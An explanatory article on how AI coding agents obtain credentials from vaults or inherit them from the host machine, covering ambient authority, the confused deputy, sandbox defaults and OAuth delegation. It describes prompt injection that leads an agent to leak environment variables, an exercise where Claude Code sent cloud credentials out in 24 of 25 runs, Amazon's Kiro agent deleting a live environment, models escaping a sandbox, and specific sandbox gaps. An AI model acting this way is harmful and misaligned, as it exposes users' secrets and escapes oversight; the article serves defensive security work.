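# Credentials for AI agents: vault-issued secrets, expiry and permissions inherited from the host

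## What credentials, vaults and AI agents are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on other computer systems by reading files, running commands, querying databases and sending requests to online services. Most of these systems require each request to carry a credential, such as a password, key, token or certificate, to prove that it should be allowed. An agent can either use credentials already held by the machine it runs on or get its own from a vault, a service that stores secrets or creates them on request, verifies the requester and logs each release. The vault limits what the agent's credential permits and how long it works.

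Companies adopted vaults for ordinary server software, whose behaviour programmers fix in advance. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, which changes how much it can do with a credential it can reach.

### The agent loop, and where credentials enter it

The programmer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). A tool is a function that the harness, the program surrounding the model, makes available to the model. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, the harness extracts the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model (Willison, *How coding agents work*). The most powerful tools can run any terminal command or any code.

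*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the sequence for Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

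For example, a developer asks a coding agent on their laptop to find and fix the cause of a failed test on staging. Staging is the copy of a company's system where engineers try out changes before customers get them. The agent must read one table in the staging database and push one branch, a separate line of changes, to the company's code repository. This job involves credentials at four points.

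The harness needs a credential before any work starts. Codex sends each prompt to the model service as a web request with an Authorization header, the field that carries the credential. The harness adds that header, so the model doesn't need the credential.

The work environment is the container, virtual machine or workspace in which the agent runs code, in this case the user's laptop. Codex's shell tool starts new processes there. Unless a sandbox stops it, such a process can read the files its user can read, along with the environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to programs. Docker's *Credentials*, a manual page for the company's agent sandboxes, warns that shell environment variables are plain text and visible to the user's other processes. Codex has a sandbox, but Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides; tools from outside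 suppliers must enforce their own limits. Moving everything into one container does not by itself isolate the credentials. In that arrangement, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, they sit right next to the agent and the code it executes.

A credential can also end up in the model's context, the text that the model receives. Nobody has to put it there on purpose. If the agent opens a configuration file to find the database's address and the password is on the next line, the harness appends both to the prompt. As Bolin describes it, Codex sends the whole conversation again with each request, so the password would travel to the model service at every later step, at least until Codex condensed the conversation to save space. (A credential broker, a component that adds the real key to requests outside the agent's environment, is Anthropic's suggestion for keeping the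 key out of the agent's sight.)

The fourth place is the remote service, here the database or the code host, which checks the credential. It receives a request and a proof, but not the developer's instruction or the text that led the model to make the request.

### How services check a credential

In *What are dynamic secrets, and why do I need them?*, Dadgar describes a secret as any information that can authenticate or authorize its holder. Five kinds of secret matter most for agents.

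| Credential | What it is | How a service checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A string that goes with an account name | Runs it through a one-way function and compares the result with the one on file |
| API key | A long random string that identifies a program or account | Looks up the key and finds the account behind it |
| OAuth access token | A string that stands for a user's permission to a program, usually for a limited time | Verifies the issuer's signature or looks up the token, then checks its expiry and permissions |
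| OAuth refresh token | A longer-lived string that a program exchanges for new access tokens | The server that issued it checks it; the service with the data never needs it |
| Certificate | A signed statement that links a name to a public key | Verifies the signature and dates, then requires proof that the client holds the matching private key |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. The user approves the request, an authorization server issues an access token, and the program presents that token to the service that holds the data. The token is usually a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012) define in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* as one that anyone who has it can use in the same way, without proving they hold a cryptographic key.

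API keys work the same way, and in practice so do most passwords. A certificate is different because a copy of it is useless without the private key, but someone who also copies the key file can use the certificate as easily as a stolen password. When an agent uses a static API key, the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised machine or from a call that an attacker has induced, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026).

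A refresh token is used to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, notes that long agent tasks may outlast their first access token and need a way to renew it. Keeping a refresh token in the work environment undoes much of the benefit of a short-lived access token, since anyone who copies the refresh token may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens.

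### Authentication, authorization and least privilege

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may perform the requested action. The OAuth standard gives failures of each a different error code. A service that receives an expired or revoked token should answer 401, and the program may fetch a new token and try again. A token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the service should answer 403, and a new token with the same scope will not help.

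South frames the authorization question for an agent as whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this person or organisation, at this time. Authentication establishes only the "who", and ordinary OAuth scopes cover little of the rest. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as "files.read" does not encode the purpose of the task or the set of documents it concerns. If the coding agent holds a token for the whole repository and pushes to the wrong branch, both the authentication check and the scope check can pass. The model's own choice does not count as a check either. Surapani and colleagues treat a tool call as a proposal that some component outside the model must allow or refuse.

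Security engineers rely on least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires, and only while the job lasts. The rule limits the damage a bad request can do, but doesn't stop the program from making one.

### Why agents differ from ordinary programs

Least privilege is easiest to apply to software that does the same thing every day. Surapani and colleagues describe a conventional service account as running a stable program against resources fixed in advance, so an engineer can read the code, list the calls and grant only the permissions those calls need. An agent chooses among its tools at run time, so its operator has to grant permissions before anyone knows which calls it will make. The easy way to avoid interruptions is to grant too many. South states that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege.

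Agents do not need an entirely new kind of security. South also argues that an agent calling an outside service acts as a client application like any other, and that years of OAuth practice carry over. He thinks existing standards work well for a single company's agent using internal tools while its user waits. Problems arise with long unattended tasks, several organisations, or several users with different permissions.

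A second difference, which bears more directly on credentials, is that agents read text written by strangers and can act on it. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's interest. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves, without interacting with the agent directly. It cites cases in which attackers used prompt injection to get into private code repositories.

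Suppose the staging table has a column of customer comments, and one comment contains an instruction to print the environment variables and add them to the next commit. The harness appends that row to the prompt like any other tool output. The model may well ignore the instruction, but nothing in the loop guarantees that it will. If the model complies, the attacker has used the agent's credentials without holding any of them. Ordinary programs have a similar problem when a bug lets data run as a command, but programmers can fix the bug. An agent is harder to fix in this way because it is meant to act on what it reads.

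### What a vault does, and two kinds of database login

Vaults address a problem that predates AI agents. HashiCorp's *What is Vault?*, the introduction to a widely used vault product called Vault, describes passwords and keys scattered in plain text across source code and configuration files, so that nobody can tell who has access to what. Vault keeps these secrets encrypted in one place. A client (a person, machine or program) first proves its identity, which Vault checks against an outside source such as GitHub or a company directory. Vault then matches the client to a policy and issues a token that lets the client obtain the secrets the policy allows. An audit log records the activity.

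The client may receive a static secret or a dynamic one. A static secret stays valid until someone changes or revokes it. For example, a staging database might have a login named "staging_app", whose password an engineer set last year and every developer has in a configuration file. Putting the password in a vault protects the stored copy, but anyone who has ever copied the password can still use it. Vault can also replace the password on a schedule while keeping the same username, which HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* calls a static role. Every authorized client then gets the current password. If the password changes every Saturday, a copy taken on Sunday works for most of a week.

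A dynamic secret does not exist until a client requests it. HashiCorp's *Why We Need Dynamic Secrets* gives the sequence: Vault connects to the database with a privileged login, creates a new username and password for this one client, and later deletes that username when the lease (the vault's record of the secret and its lifetime) runs out. The lifetime in that illustration is seven days; the sample configuration in the product manual uses one hour. For the coding agent, starting at 14:00, the commands to the database might be these:

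```sql
CREATE ROLE "agent-7f3a" WITH LOGIN PASSWORD '...' VALID UNTIL '2026-10-07 14:20+00';
GRANT SELECT ON test_results TO "agent-7f3a";
```

The first line creates a login whose password stops working after twenty minutes. The second gives it read-only access to one table. The second line needs care because the sample in HashiCorp's *PostgreSQL database secrets engine* grants read access to every table in the schema, the named group to which a table belongs. A dynamic secret can be short-lived and still allow far too much access. HashiCorp notes in a tutorial that the database enforces the expiry date even if the vault is offline.

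HashiCorp argues for dynamic secrets on the premise that applications leak credentials. They write their settings to log files, and their crash reports and debugging pages expose passwords. A leaked credential does less harm if it expires soon. Giving each client its own login also helps after an incident, because the username in the database's log identifies the client, and an operator can remove that login without cutting off every other program. HashiCorp sells the product, but these arguments follow from how dynamic secrets work, so accepting them doesn't require trusting the company.

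Short-lived logins still have limits. A script that steals the agent's login at 14:05 can use it for fifteen minutes, and reading a table takes seconds. Vault also needs a standing database login that can create and delete others. HashiCorp recommends using a dedicated account for this and having Vault change its password so that no person knows it. This is sensible, but the vault itself remains a very valuable target.

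### What the job needs and what the laptop holds

The coding agent needs two permissions for about twenty minutes. The right-hand column below is an illustrative inventory of a developer's laptop. Real inventories vary, but few developers would find this one unusual.

| What the job needs | What the laptop might hold |
|---|---|
| Read access to one staging table | The shared "staging_app" login, which can read and change every table |
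| Permission to push one branch | An SSH key, a private key for logging in to remote systems, that works for every repository the developer can change |
| Nothing further | A cloud login that reaches the live system, a token for publishing software packages, API keys in environment variables, and signed-in browser sessions |
| About twenty minutes | Hours for some sessions; months or years for keys that nobody replaces |

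An agent that the developer starts from a terminal can often use many of the credentials in the right-hand column. These credentials are ambient, meaning that the agent has access to them because of where it runs, though no one granted them for the task. This is convenient because the developer can start the agent with one command, without setting up a vault or writing a policy.

The permissions in the left-hand column are much safer, but not harmless. The job requires both permission to read data and a tool that can transmit it, a combination that Surapani and colleagues list among their threats. An agent with only these two permissions could still follow instructions in a planted comment to copy the table into the branch and push it. It could not touch the live system or the other repositories.

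## Permissions an agent inherits from its host

The developer in the example never decided to let the coding agent publish software packages or log in to the live system, but the laptop's credentials let it do both. Security engineers call this ambient authority, which means a process can act on a resource because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it permission for the task.

When an agent is granted authority for a task, a person decides, directly or through a written policy, that the agent may do something specific, such as read one table until 14:20, and the agent receives a credential for that job. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) contrasts two ways of recording who may use what. With an access control list, each resource has a list of the accounts that may use it, so an agent that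 presents the developer's login can use every resource whose list includes the developer. In the scheme the paper proposes, the agent instead presents a signed token that names the agent, the resource, the limits on its use and an expiry date. The token scheme is only a proposal, but the paper's account of access control lists is a fair description of how most laptops work.

A process with ambient authority also never has to specify which permission it is using. It names a resource, and the request succeeds if any permission available to the process allows it. This is convenient, but a computing company once lost its billing records because of it.

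### The confused deputy

The loss happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how it happened.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they changed the compiler to record them in another file in SYSX.
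3. To make this work, they gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory.
4. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The compiler had its licence, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

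It is hard to say which line of code was wrong. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler can't refuse to write in other people's directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write in SYSX, because some users may be entitled to write there. It could check for the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the staff added the licence.

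Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with authority from two sources and could not specify which one it meant to use. It had the user's permissions for the user's file and its own licence for the statistics. To fix this, Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler had opened the debugging file with only the user's authority, the request for BILL would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of permission on the system did not concern files.

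He came to favour fixing this with capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorize its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

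In the staging example, the agent takes the compiler's place. A stranger's comment in the database names something the stranger can't reach, such as another repository. The agent requests it, and the code host accepts the developer's valid credential. Like the Tymshare user, the stranger supplies only a name and relies on someone else's permission.

The agent's position is worse than the compiler's in two ways. Tymshare's user was a customer with an account, but the author of the comment needs no account on any of the systems involved. Prompt injection can also change what the agent tries to do, whereas the compiler treated the user's file name only as a file name.

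This makes Tymshare's own solution a poor fit for agents. An agent would have to declare whose authority it was acting on for each request, and the declaration would come from the same model that had just read the comment. Capabilities look more promising because they take the choice away from the model. The security company Semgrep recommends them for agents for this reason in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). An agent that holds a capability for one branch of one repository can't push to another, whatever it reads, though it can still misuse the branch it has.

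### How the credentials reach the agent

An agent can reach the developer's credentials in at least six ways, which differ in whether the agent can copy the secret or only use it. In every case the remote service checks only the credential, so it can't tell whether a person or a program decided to send the request.

Environment variables are the simplest route, because a program normally gets a copy of the variables of whatever program started it.

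```sh
export STAGING_DB_URL='postgres://staging_app:...@db.staging.internal/app'
coding-agent
```

The first line may have been in the terminal's startup file for a year. The second starts the agent, which inherits the variable and passes it to the commands it runs and the programs those commands start. If the developer later deletes the variable in the terminal, the running agent keeps its copy. The agent sends the database the name "staging_app" and the right password, exactly as the developer would.

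Many tools keep their keys in files in the user's home directory. The tools for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, use one called `~/.aws/credentials`. The developer may have set this file so that only its owner can read it, but that doesn't stop the agent, because the operating system applies the rule to accounts and the agent's processes run under the owner's account. AWS tools sign each request with the key. A valid signature proves that the sender had the key, but not whether the developer typed the command or a model generated it.

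An SSH agent is a small helper program, unrelated to AI agents, that keeps an unlocked private key in memory so the developer doesn't have to type a passphrase at every connection. Other programs send it data to sign through a socket, a local channel whose location is stored in another environment variable. A program can't extract the key this way, but it can obtain signatures, and one signature is enough to log in. The code host accepts the login because the signature matches the public key it has on file for the developer.

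An agent can use a command-line tool that the developer has already logged in to, without having to find a secret. For example, the developer may have signed in to the code host's tool months ago. The tool saved a token then and now adds it to every request, including those the agent makes by running the tool. The code host receives the developer's usual token from the official program, so the agent's request looks ordinary.

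An agent can also inherit browser sessions. After someone signs in, a website gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends with each later request and the site accepts in place of the password and any second check. An agent that operates the developer's own browser therefore starts out signed in to whatever the developer is signed in to. The website receives the usual cookie from the usual browser and network address. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a feature of this kind, which runs on the user's desktop with a permission prompt for each application. A coding agent confined to the terminal would have to extract the cookies from the browser's files, which is harder.

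An agent running on a rented server can get permissions through the cloud provider's metadata service. The customer attaches a role, meaning a set of permissions, to the machine. Programs on that machine can then get temporary credentials for the role from a local address, commonly 169.254.169.254, without storing a password. Some providers ask for an extra header or a preliminary token, but any program on the machine can supply those. A storage service that receives the credential can identify the role but not the program using it, because a web application, a backup script and an agent on the same server all use the same role.

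An agent may also find credentials in its working directory, though it needs that directory for the job and so doesn't exactly inherit it. In its guide to deploying agents securely, Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, and advises operators to remove the files that hold them before giving the agent access.

A service can sometimes guess whether a request came from an agent or from the developer whose credentials it uses. An agent may identify itself in a request header, but the program that sends a request also writes its headers, so they don't prove what sent it. Docker describes such an exchange, from the cloud service's side, as "an authenticated principal with sufficient permissions making a request". The same ambiguity makes it harder to investigate an incident afterwards. When hostile text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows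 only a successful, authorized call, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and that call is recorded under the developer's name.

The remedy would be to give agents their own identities, but companies haven't settled how to do this. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, gets a separate, limited token for each session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's login. Anthropic expects that agents in general may partly have their own identities and partly act as extensions of their users.

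### Two cases that test the definition

Suppose the developer runs the agent in a container and sets one environment variable, a key that can read the test results table. The developer chose this key for this job, so it is not ambient for the agent. To run the tests, the agent installs a software package, whose code runs in the same container and receives the same variable. Nobody granted the package access, so the key is ambient for the package. If the developer leaves the container running and later asks the agent to redesign a web page, the key becomes ambient for the agent too. Whether a credential is ambient therefore depends on which process uses it and for what task.

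The other case is a server with a cloud role that can only read from one storage folder. The role is narrow, its credentials expire within hours, and no password is stored on disk. This is still ambient authority, because every process on the server can get those credentials whatever it is doing. Read-only access reduces the harm by preventing changes, and Anthropic remarks that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to the live system. But it doesn't prevent disclosure, which is the main worry if the folder holds customer records. If the team had started a fresh server for one task, with a role written for that task, the role would be in the same position as the key in the container.

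A permission that an agent inherits from its host can be narrow. Inherited permission to read a single harmless file is much safer than a login that a vault issues for one job but that opens the entire database.

### What a sandboxed agent can read by default

Many coding agents come with a sandbox, but whether it keeps the agent away from the laptop's credentials depends on the defaults. According to Anthropic's manual, the Claude Code sandbox is off until somebody turns it on. It doesn't run on native Windows, and on other systems, if a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Once the sandbox is on, the operating system limits the agent's shell commands as follows.

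| What the command tries to use | Default inside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Files, for reading | The whole computer except certain denied directories; credential files remain readable |
| Environment variables | All those the command inherits, unless someone lists them for removal |
| Files, for writing | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds |
| The network | No outside host until the user, a rule or the permission mode allows it |

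The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, according to the manual, so a sandboxed command in the staging example can read the AWS key file, the private SSH keys and the database password in `STAGING_DB_URL`. The sandbox's limits apply only to shell commands. Claude Code's file-reading tool follows separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the tool from reading it.

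*Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the sandbox, says that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". Under the defaults in the manual, this depends on the network limit, because a command can read the key but can't send it to a host that nobody has allowed. Anthropic is right that a sandbox needs both file and network limits to work, and the protection is real but weaker than the quotation suggests. The manual warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for data to leave, and a developer whose agent pushes branches to GitHub will want to allow that domain.

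Another difficulty for the staging job is that most database drivers ignore the sandbox's proxy, the program that all its network traffic must pass through, so they can't connect even to a host on the allowed list. The manual suggests running the script that needs the database outside the sandbox, with the user's full access, and notes that Claude can edit such a script if the file is in the working directory. On a Mac, git over SSH also fails, and the command-line tools for GitHub and Google's cloud may fail too. For those tools the manual again suggests an exception, and notes that a tool outside the sandbox uses its stored credentials. The commands most likely to need an exception are therefore the ones that use credentials.

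An agent can also inherit permissions through two less obvious routes, local sockets and the cloud metadata address. On Linux, blocking local sockets, including the SSH agent's, requires an optional component. The sandbox's proxy refuses hostnames that resolve to the metadata address, but it treats requests to the numerical address itself like requests to any other host, allowing or refusing them based on the allowed list and the permission mode. The mode that skips permission prompts allows these requests by default.

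A careful user can close most of these gaps. One setting removes named variables and blocks named files, another blocks reads across the home directory, and a third gives commands a placeholder and has the proxy insert the real key. Blocking the home directory is better than listing credentials one by one, because a list works only if the user remembers them all, and the example laptop has keys that its owner may not have thought about for years.

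### Anthropic's exercise of February 2026

Anthropic has published a small test of what can happen when an agent can reach its user's cloud credentials. In a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a message that looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help with a task. The message included a ready-made prompt, which the employee gave to Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine instructions, but one step asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic then ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials out in 24 of those runs.

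All 25 runs used one prompt, which a skilled researcher had written to succeed, so the figure isn't a general success rate for such attacks. Anthropic doesn't name the model. One employee fell for the message, and Anthropic doesn't say how many others received one. The result does show that, on this prompt, the model almost always complied when a seemingly routine task included posting a key to a stranger's server.

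Anthropic explains that the safeguards built into the model and around it did not intervene because they are based on the user's intent. They check for a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, which is how they can catch instructions planted in a web page or a file. Here there was no mismatch, since the harmful step was in the user's own request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. That may be a little generous to the model, since some contractors would have balked at sending a key file to an unknown address, though a busy one might well have sent it.

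A result from the same article shows how much the source of an instruction matters. On the security firm Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 24 runs, which came from a different test and possibly a different model. Still, a company that relied only on the benchmark would have badly misjudged its exposure to a convincing email.

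This incident fits the Trojan horse, a companion problem Hardy mentions, better than his confused deputy. Hardy's compiler mixed up two sources of authority, whereas Claude Code had one user, who gave it one set of instructions. In the Trojan horse problem, a program gets all the authority of whoever runs it, though someone else may have written it. A pasted prompt is a program in this sense. Ambient authority makes both problems worse by giving a program access that its task doesn't require. The employee's task, as the employee understood it, didn't need the cloud key, but the key was on the machine and the agent could read it.

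Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or by blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose. The default sandbox would have done only part of this. It leaves the file readable. In an interactive session, it normally prompts the user about a request to a new host, so the employee who had just been fooled would have decided whether to allow it.

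After the exercise, someone posted the working prompt in the company's chat system for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read that chat. The staff added a marker to the thread to alert them if an agent picked up the prompt.

### The Kiro outage

An agent with inherited permissions can do damage without any attacker. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article from February 2026, describes an incident with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, and that a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers followed. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", as quoted in The Standard's account of the report. The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving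 Amazon's own AI tools.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company said the event affected one service, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It attributed the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the claim of a second outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack more specifically that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected".

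Amazon's account and the newspaper's disagree much more about blame than about the mechanism. In its post, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, and says the role allowed too much. With a narrower role, the cloud service would have refused Kiro's ill-judged deletion and returned an error. Amazon's version therefore supports the case against inherited permissions at least as well as the newspaper's does. Amazon is also right that a person with that role could have made the same mistake, though an engineer fixing a small fault might not have deleted the whole environment.

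Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that at least some engineers previously had access without review. Fortune (2026) later reported that internal Amazon documents had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause.

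More detailed accounts of the outage call for caution. Docker, for instance, quotes the engineer's request word for word and describes how Kiro weighed its options, but cites no source for either. It also uses the story to promote a sandbox it sells. Both sides accept, or at least don't dispute, only that the agent made the change, the engineer's role permitted it, and a service went down.

### Older tools had the same access

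A sceptic could argue that the permissions an agent inherits are nothing new. Build tools, editor extensions and package installers have run under the developer's account for decades, and they can also read every file in the home directory. Anthropic describes its typical Claude Code user as someone who already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Amazon used a version of this argument to defend Kiro.

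The objection is correct about the access. Agents created none of the six inheritance routes, and Hardy's compiler predates agents. Malicious packages can steal credentials through the same routes, so a developer who worries about agents but installs packages without concern is being inconsistent.

Agents and package installers differ in how an attacker gets to use their access. To misuse a package installer, an attacker has to get hostile code into a package or find a bug in the installer. An attacker can misuse an agent through prompt injection, which can take as little as one paragraph placed where the agent will read it. Far more people can write text that an agent might read than can publish a package that a given developer will install.

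The Kiro outage points to a second difference between installers and agents, which matters even when no attacker is involved. An installer mostly leaves its broad access unused, so an unneeded credential on the laptop is mainly a risk if someone steals it. An agent looks for ways to reach its goal, so it may also use that credential itself. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody had written down. It has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

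### Approval prompts

The other common defence is that the agent needs the user's approval to act. The argument is that if a person checks each step, it matters less what the agent's permissions allow. Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but required approval for writing files, running commands and using the network.

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of fatigue, and says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because perfectly attentive users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the approved requests were harmful. The inference is still plausible, because few people read their hundredth dialog box as carefully as their first. Anthropic also acted on it, and in its internal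 use the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

Experienced users set the agent to proceed without asking roughly twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often while it worked. This is a sensible way to supervise a competent assistant on a long job, but it protects credentials poorly because sending a key to another server takes less than a second and no interruption can bring it back.

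An approval prompt shows the user a command, but not the credentials that the command and its child processes can reach. Even an attentive developer who approves "run the tests" cannot tell from the prompt that a test file now reads the environment variables. In the February exercise, the user wanted the agent to carry out the instructions and would probably have approved each step. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default. That default did not prevent the deletion, because someone had either changed the setting or approved the action.

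A prompt also has to appear before the code it controls runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest, opening someone else's repository to review a change ran a command that its author had put in a settings file. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the files take effect only after the user consents.

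Anthropic has since used a second model to handle some of the approvals by classifying commands as safe or risky. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its instructions. The classifier probably catches actions that a tired or bored developer would approve, but those it misses still run with access to whatever credentials the laptop holds.

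## How an agent obtains a secret from a vault

A vault could give a coding agent a twenty-minute login to one table, so the agent doesn't need the developer's own database passwords. To get that login, the agent must first prove its identity to the vault, which requires another credential that the agent must already have.

### The first credential

The obvious way to give an agent access to the vault is with a password, which the developer might keep in a file or an environment variable. Any process that can read that password can collect whatever the vault would give the agent. Even after the staging password is moved off the laptop, such a process could still use the vault password to get it.

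Engineers call this first credential "secret zero". SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), an article from a project that sets standards for program identity, describes a typical chain. The database password is in Vault, a token unlocks Vault, a build system delivers the token, and the build system logs in with a password that nothing else protects. According to the article, such credentials usually last a long time because people are afraid to change them. They also work for anyone who reads the file that contains them.

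HashiCorp cites the GhostAction attack of 2025, in which thieves took thousands of secrets from automated build systems, and research in which 70% of leaked secrets still worked two or more years later. Replacing the vault password every day would shorten the time a leaked password stays usable, but the person or program delivering each new password would also need a credential.

### An identity from the platform

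The platform that started the program can solve this by confirming the program's identity. The platform already has a record of which program it started and where, so the program doesn't need a stored password. Engineers call an identity confirmed this way a workload identity.

Suppose the company runs its coding agent on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Kubernetes starts the agent in a pod, a set of one or more containers that it manages as a unit, and puts a token in a file there. The token identifies the pod's service account, an account for a program rather than a person. It is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text containing statements, called claims, and the issuer's signature. The claims give the service account, its namespace (a named division of the cluster), the intended recipient or "audience", and an expiry time. Anyone who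 has the token can read the claims, but changing them invalidates the signature.

HashiCorp's *Kubernetes auth method* describes the login to Vault:

1. The agent's program reads the token from the file and sends it to Vault, with the name of the Vault role it wants.
2. Vault asks Kubernetes whether the token is genuine and still valid.
3. Vault compares the service account, namespace and audience with those the role accepts.
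4. If they match, Vault returns a token of its own, which lets the program request the secrets that the role's policies allow.

Nobody has to store a password for the agent. A stolen Kubernetes token also stops working when Kubernetes deletes the pod, if Vault checks the token with Kubernetes at each login. Vault can instead verify the token's signature itself, but then it accepts a stolen token until the token expires, so HashiCorp recommends short-lived tokens in that case.

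The default token lifetimes are much longer than a twenty-minute job requires. HashiCorp notes that Kubernetes currently extends the tokens it puts in containers to a year, to ease the move to short-lived ones. The manual's sample login response shows a Vault token that lasts 32 days, although the sample role on the same page sets one hour. Vault also needs permission to check tokens with Kubernetes, and one of the setups in the manual gives it a long-lived Kubernetes token for this, which reintroduces a static secret on the vault's side. If Vault runs in a Kubernetes pod, HashiCorp recommends that it use that pod's token, which can be short-lived.

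SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, extends this idea to programs outside Kubernetes. Its reference software, SPIRE, consists of a server and a helper program that runs on each machine. The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a key that never leaves a security chip. When a program requests an identity, the helper looks up the program's details in the operating system, such as its user account or container image, instead of asking for a password. It compares these details with records that engineers have already written of which programs should get which identities.

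If the details match a record, the program receives an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), a short-lived certificate or JWT that contains a name such as `spiffe://prod.example.com/payments/api` and the SPIRE server's signature. A service such as a vault verifies the signature against a trust bundle, the set of public certificates it trusts for checking signatures, and then looks up the permissions assigned to that name.

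HashiCorp claims that workload identity eliminates secret zero, the first credential a program needs to obtain its other secrets. This is true for the program, which no longer stores a password, but the company running it now depends on whoever controls the signing keys and the records. The SPIFFE project acknowledges this and argues that a company relying on a cloud provider's checks makes the provider its root of trust. Workload identity is still better for most companies, because a few well-guarded servers are easier to protect than a password on every machine.

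A more serious limitation for agents is that workload identity identifies the container or account in which a program runs, so anything running there, including a command the agent runs, can usually obtain the same identity. South adds that a workload identity doesn't describe the agent's model, version or capabilities. It also depends on control of the machines, so an outside company that can't inspect them has little reason to trust it.

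### Acting on behalf of a user

Even a perfect workload identity doesn't identify the person the agent is working for. If fifty developers share one agent service, the vault has to give that service enough access for all fifty, and the vault's log shows the same name for each of them.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out a standard way for a program to request a token on a user's behalf. The program sends an authorization server a token it already holds and asks for a different one. The request must include a subject token, which identifies the person the program is working for. It may also include an actor token, which identifies the party that will act, and may specify the service and scope the program wants. The authorization server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and issues the new token. In the standard's main example, a front-end service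 exchanges a user's token for one it can use at a backend service for sixty seconds.

If the program sends only a subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token identifies only the user, and a service that receives it can't distinguish the program from that user. If the program also sends an actor token, the server can issue a token for delegation, which identifies both. For the staging job, its contents might be:

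```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://staging-tools.example.com",
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "scope": "test-results.read",
  "exp": 1791381900
}
```

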